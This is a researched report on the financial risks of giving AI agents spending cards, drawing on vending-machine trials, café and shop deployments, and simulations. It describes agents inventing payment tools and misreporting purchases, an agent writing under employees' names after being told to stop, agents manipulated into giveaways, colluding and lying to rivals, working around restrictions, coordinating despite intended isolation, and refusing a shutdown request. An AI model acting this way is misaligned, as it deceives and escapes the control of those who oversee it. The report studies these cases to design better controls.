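Lin and Wang report that Stripe's models detected 6.2 times as many abusive trials in February 2026 as in November 2025. Stripe's new control blocked more than 550,000 risky trials in its first two months at four AI businesses, saving an estimated $4.4 million in computing, or $8 per trial. Stripe's chief executive, Patrick Collison, claimed that one in six new sign-ups at AI companies came from somebody trying to steal model use (Fortune, May 2026). Sands's figure of 7% covers only people who open several accounts. Stripe later blocked more than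 3.3 million risky sign-ups for eight AI businesses in one month, according to Subscription Insider's *Stripe’s AI Commerce Launches Put New Pressure on Subscription Checkout*.

Stripe sells the tool that produces these counts, and some of the sign-ups it blocks will be legitimate. But even if the counts are too high by half, opening accounts automatically is clearly common. If each trial is worth $8 to $25, an agent would need 80 to 250 a month to match its card budget.

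An agent can also buy model use at a discount from sellers who rely on free credit. Okta, which sells software for managing logins, examined a service that pooled accounts with free AWS credit and sold access to Anthropic's models for 5% to 15% of the official price. At those rates, one agent's $2,000 would buy model use officially priced at $13,000 to $40,000, and the ten agents' $20,000 would buy $133,000 to $400,000 worth. The service takes cryptocurrency, so an agent with only a card would first have to convert its money into that. Okta also warns that such sellers can read every prompt and may substitute a cheaper model.

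### Accounts that agents open

Some providers now invite agents to sign up. Since April 2026, an agent has been able to open a Cloudflare account, start a subscription and register a web address. Stripe vouches for the user's identity, and the user has to accept Cloudflare's terms. By default, Stripe caps the agent's spending at $100 a month with each provider, so an agent that used 20 providers could spend another $2,000 a month. These accounts are tied to the user's email address, so the company can find them fairly easily.

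MuleRun's *Respect to the Man Chasing AI Immortality* describes the closest known case of an AI system collecting free accounts. MuleRun, which runs AI agents for its customers, found in April 2026 that one man had used a largely automated system to register 2,256 accounts on its platform over eight months. Agents ran on the accounts' free credit, and one of them rewrote the system's code. After MuleRun banned a large batch of accounts, that agent sped up registration while the man was asleep.

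The man valued his free resources across 11 AI platforms at $5,000 to $10,000 a month, up to half the ten agents' card budget in the example. He held 976 accounts, so each was worth roughly $5 to $10 a month, close to Morin's estimates for 2022. The system stopped working on MuleRun when the company banned the last accounts with credit.

The man wanted the accounts and told the system to create them, so this wasn't a misaligned agent. According to MuleRun, about 70% of the agents refused the tasks they received, whereas a misaligned agent working for its own ends would have no reason to refuse. The details may be unreliable, since MuleRun says that an AI agent wrote the post.

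There seems to be no published case of an agent opening accounts for purposes that no person gave it. However, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal, and opening accounts isn't among the four kinds of behaviour it lists.

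Providers that welcome agents can't block all software at sign-up. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) proposes ways to distinguish AI agents from scripted abuse, either by giving visitors a challenge or by analysing their traffic. That could stop simple scripts like PurpleUrchin's, but a misaligned agent would pass the test because it is an AI agent.

### Finding accounts that cost nothing

For the company in the example, free computing adds little to what the cards allow. Matching even one card's budget takes dozens or hundreds of free accounts, and providers close them in bulk when they notice a pattern. A single account could matter more after the company has frozen the cards and shut the agents down, because a program left running there could continue until the provider closed the account.

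The company can find the sign-up in its network logs, which record connections from its machines to outside services. An agent's first connection to a provider that the company doesn't use is worth investigating. The logs are less helpful when the company already uses the provider, because traffic to an agent's private AWS account, for example, looks much like traffic to the company's own. They also don't record what a program does once it is running on somebody else's servers.

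An account inventory, a list of every account that staff and agents hold with outside services, fills part of that gap. The company can compile one from sign-up messages sent to its email addresses, access keys in the agents' files, and small card holds that weren't followed by a purchase. It shouldn't rely on a provider's central billing list, because anyone who wants free credit may have a reason to keep an account off it. According to AWS, until recently an account lost its free credit as soon as it joined a company's central group of accounts, and joining still prevents it from earning more.

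Free usage inside the company's own accounts is easier to find. Google Cloud's billing report lists it at the normal price, next to a credit that cancels the charge. A reviewer who reads only the final column will see $0.00, so the company should check the usage column as well.

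## What have AI agents done with money they were given?

In published trials, agents have lost money mainly by making mistakes or by letting people talk them into bad deals. A few have also deceived people or worked around rules without anyone encouraging them. A spending limit caps what an agent can buy in all of these cases, but it is more dependable against mistakes because a mistaken agent doesn't look for a way around it.

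### The office vending machines

In spring 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler. Anthropic reports that Claude sold metal cubes at a loss, gave discount codes to people who pressed for them, and passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that sold online for $15.

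For a time, Claude also told customers to send payments to an account that it had made up. A reviewer who saw only the payment instructions might have suspected theft, because an agent trying to steal the shop's takings would also send customers to a different account. The reviewer would have had to check who owned the account to learn that it was a mistake.

In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal let Claude run a vending machine in its newsroom for three weeks. The agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. Nearly 70 journalists could send it messages. In the newspaper's account, reprinted by To Vima, one of them convinced the agent that it was breaking a company rule and had to stop charging, so it cut every price to zero. It also approved purchases of a PlayStation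 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, then gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newspaper later returned the console.

A PlayStation 5 costs several times the $80 limit, so a person presumably had to approve that purchase. The limit didn't stop the giveaways, because it didn't cover price cuts.

A newer version of the agent worked under a second agent, Seymour Cash, which was supposed to supervise it. A journalist showed both agents forged board minutes suspending Cash's approval powers. Cash accepted the suspension, and everything was free again.

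Anthropic used the same manager, Cash, in its own offices. Discounts fell by about 80% after Cash was introduced, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic notes that Cash and the agent it managed ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. If a manager agent were equally lenient with unwanted purchases in the running example, it would approve about $17,800 of the ten agents' $20,000 a month.

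The largest giveaway appears in Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025*, which covers seven vending machines with total sales of just over $14,000. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Andon Labs counts this as a $49,000 loss, but much of it was probably never realized because the agent later cancelled orders from the promotion.

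A company that had to honour such a promise would lose more than the ten agents can spend on their cards in two months. The card issuer couldn't prevent the loss, because the agent wouldn't have bought anything. A company that lets agents set prices, grant credit or issue refunds therefore needs a separate limit on each.

Agents also gave false accounts of how they handled payments. One told Andon Labs that it used a tool to fill an Amazon basket and stop at the final button, so that a person could keep card use "under Finance oversight". It had no such tool, and when an employee questioned the claim, it invented technical details. Andon Labs found that almost all of its agents' deception was making things up to please someone. Such inventions could still mislead a company about its payment controls, so the company should check those controls in the card's settings instead of asking the agent.

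### A shop, a café and some eggs

Andon Labs later gave agents larger budgets. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna a corporate card, with instructions to spend less than $100,000 and make a profit, according to SFist (2026). Luna hired the staff and chose the products and prices. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day and ordered too many candles.

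Rent was $7,500 a month, according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*. Over three years that comes to $270,000, well over twice Luna's budget. People signed this lease, but an agent with authority to sign contracts could take on a similar debt without using its card.

Mona, an agent at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, runs on Google's Gemini (PBS, *The barista is human*, 2026). It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It also placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees (PYMNTS, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*). To avoid fresh tomatoes spoiling, it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches (Andon Labs, quoted in Willison, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, 2026).

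Mona's emails are more worrying than its shopping. It wrote to the city's alcohol licensing department under an employee's name, reasoning that officials would answer a person faster. Nobody had asked for this deception, and Mona repeated it under another colleague's name after someone told it to stop. This was misaligned conduct, even though Mona was still trying to get the café its licence. An agent willing to use an employee's name for that purpose might also use one to approve a purchase.

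In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator, an early agent that could use websites, to find cheap eggs. It ordered a dozen for $31.43, including delivery, without checking with him, although OpenAI had designed it to ask before buying.

Newer agents seem harder to fool. In 2026, about 25 Fortune journalists tested an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that it rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper and refused to buy firearms. But when it had dozens of requests at once, it recorded items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the event.

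The agent also refused a journalist's request to shut itself down and hand control to a person. The refusal may have been correct, since an agent that any stranger can switch off isn't much use. But because an agent may refuse to stop, a company should stop its spending by freezing the card at the issuer, which doesn't require the agent's cooperation.

The table shows how the example's card controls would have handled these cases.

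| What happened | Main cause | Effect of the example's controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude sent customers to an invented account | Error | None, because the money was coming in |
| Claude cut all prices to zero | Manipulation | None |
| Claude bought a PlayStation 5 | Manipulation | The category lock would probably block it |
| An agent gave away $49,000 of credit | Manipulation and poor judgement | None |
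| Mona placed ten orders in 48 hours | Error | The category lock would block a catering supplier, but ten small software orders would pass |
| Operator bought eggs | Error | The category lock would block a grocer |
| Mona wrote under employees' names | Misaligned conduct | None |

The runaway cloud bills reported elsewhere also seem to have been errors.

### Suppliers that cheat

Real trials are too few to compare models, so researchers also use simulations. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run online shops for a simulated year, five times each. Every agent started with 100,000 yuan and had to find suppliers, negotiate prices and sell the goods. Of the 576 suppliers, 152 were fraudulent. Some inflated their prices, while others delivered only 60% to 70% of an order or sent defective goods.

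All 18 models paid some of the fraudulent suppliers. The share of order spending that went to these suppliers ranged from 0.12% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 20.11% for Qwen3.5-Plus. At those rates, the example's ten agents would pay them between $288 and about $48,300 of their $240,000 a year. The agents would lose less because most of the fraudulent suppliers delivered something.

These shares aren't forecasts for a real company, because Fan and colleagues made about a quarter of the suppliers fraudulent, presumably far more than a company meets among established software sellers. The results also varied so much between runs that small differences in rank mean little. The researchers work at Alibaba, whose models were among the 18.

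Of the agents' 1,141 agreements with fraudulent suppliers, 943 involved an item that the agent bought from the same supplier at least twice. The simulation never showed an agent which supplier had sent a bad batch, and most agents evidently didn't work it out. A company could reduce such losses by having someone check the first delivery from each new supplier before an agent can order again.

GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, turning 100,000 yuan into about 1.43 million, but it sent 18.48% of its order spending to fraudulent suppliers. A manager who looked only at its profit would have had little reason to check its purchases.

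The benchmark suggests that some models would readily pay a fake supplier that another agent had set up. It doesn't measure misaligned conduct, because the agents tested were the victims.

### Emails between trading agents

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied how competing agents treat one another. The simulation usually had four agents, which ran rival vending machines for a year and could email each other and transfer money or products. Their instructions were to make a profit, and neither encouraged nor forbade deception.

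The researchers used a language model to classify 2,583 emails from 20 runs, then checked factual claims against the simulator's records. They counted 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning the email contained a threat, manipulation, a proposal to coordinate prices or a false factual claim. About 65% of the misaligned emails were false claims and about 21% concerned collusion.

Many of the false claims may have been mistakes. Li and colleagues had summaries of the agent's reasoning for 218 of the misaligned emails, and these confirmed a misaligned intention in 33. None of those 33 was a false factual claim. But they also found 69 emails that looked harmless although the agent's reasoning showed that it was knowingly misrepresenting something. The summaries leave out part of the reasoning, so the true numbers could be higher.

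One author labelled the 50 emails used to test the classifier, which found only 57% of those the author considered misaligned. Two other models gave overall rates of 11.5% and 10.4%, so the result doesn't depend much on which model did the classifying. One of the researchers co-founded Andon Labs, which runs the simulation.

The findings on payments matter most for a company with agent cards. The agents made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked against their own account records. In 73% of these cases, the agent had looked at the records within the previous simulated day. If an agent in the example reports that it has spent $1,200 this month, the company should check the issuer's figure, even if it doesn't suspect the agent of lying.

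Agents have also misused money in ways that help their owners. In another vending simulation, an agent promised customers refunds that it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. A card limit would not detect an unpaid refund, which would make the owner's accounts look better.

### Working around restrictions

In the incidents described in Anthropic's October 2026 report on unintended actions, Claude mostly worked around the restrictions it met instead of stopping, generally to finish a task somebody had given it. The report wasn't about spending, but it is relevant to how an agent might react to a budget.

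A declined payment is also a restriction. An agent that treats it as an obstacle might split the purchase, find a seller with a different category code or use another card number it can see. It might do this only to finish its task, not to gain anything for itself. Suppose one of the example's agents has a monthly budget of $2,000 and a project that needs $3,000 of software. If it can read a second agent's card number, it might charge the remaining $1,000 to that card.

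The agent could not spend more than the company's $20,000 total unless it could also reach money outside the ten cards. An agent that works around rules for good reasons can therefore cause the same loss as one with bad aims.

### Agents that pool their resources

A limit on each agent works best if agents go wrong separately. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR published evidence that they may go wrong together, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It examined an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them had communicated, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

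The case shows that agents can coordinate even when their operator believes they can't. But these agents weren't spending money, and a company with ten purchasing agents is a very different setting.

Suppose each of the example's agents has a 5% chance of diverting its whole budget over a year. The chance that all ten do so is about one in ten trillion if the agents are independent, but one in 20 if either all of them do it or none do. The average loss is $12,000 a year in both cases, but in the second the company has a realistic chance of losing the full $240,000.

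Pooling makes larger purchases possible without raising the $20,000 monthly maximum. By saving for two months in one prepaid cloud account, ten agents could afford a $33,000 GPU reservation that no single agent could pay for with a year's budget.

Agents can keep deals with each other, at least in simulations. Li and colleagues found that agents kept 57% of the promises to transfer money or products that they made in misaligned emails, compared with 32% of those in neutral ones. But in a later contest between rival agents on the same kind of simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The ten agents in the example work for one company and have no such reason to betray each other, so their cooperation might well be more stable.

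### Has any agent diverted card funds for its own ends?

There seems to be no published case of an AI agent diverting money from a card for its own ends. Andon Labs checked its vending agents for power-seeking. Its staff read almost every customer conversation, and AI monitors read the agents' other output. The company found that the agents went no further than trying to win customers and enter new markets, as a growing business would. None refused to be shut down, and no agent tried to bypass its manager during a months-long deployment.

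This is useful evidence that agents don't routinely steal. The trials were small and closely watched, so somebody would probably have noticed if most agents had diverted a large part of their budgets.

This record is much weaker evidence about rare or careful diversion. The vending agents had little opportunity to divert money, because Andon Labs' staff helped place their orders and Anthropic withheld a payment interface so that a person would check each purchase. Andon Labs also acknowledges that its real-time monitors often couldn't verify whether an agent was telling the truth. The number of trials is tiny too. If the seven machines, the newsroom, the shop and the café count as ten independent tests, finding no diversion is compatible with a true rate as high as about one in four.

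Many more companies now give agents cards, but it is too early to conclude much from the lack of reports that agents have diverted money. If diversion by agents took 14 months to detect, like the median billing scheme, a scheme that began when Corpay launched its agent card in July 2026 would be detected in September 2027. Companies also don't have to publish what they find, and some may never notice the diversion, since detection software can miss agents that rotate payments among recipients.

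Constructed tests give agents opportunities to do harm that they mostly lacked in real trials. In *AM-BENCH*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models ordinary office tasks in 35 scenarios. While working, the agent discovered a threat, such as a cut to its computing or data access, and a chance to respond harmfully. The rates of misaligned behaviour differed by as much as 62 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rates, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed near zero.

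Every scenario contained a temptation, so the rates don't measure how often a company's agents would misbehave in normal work. A company that chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 for its ten agents because it scored well in these scenarios could still find them fixing prices with a competitor's agents. In Li and colleagues' simulation, that model was one of three whose misaligned emails consisted largely of explicit proposals to collude.
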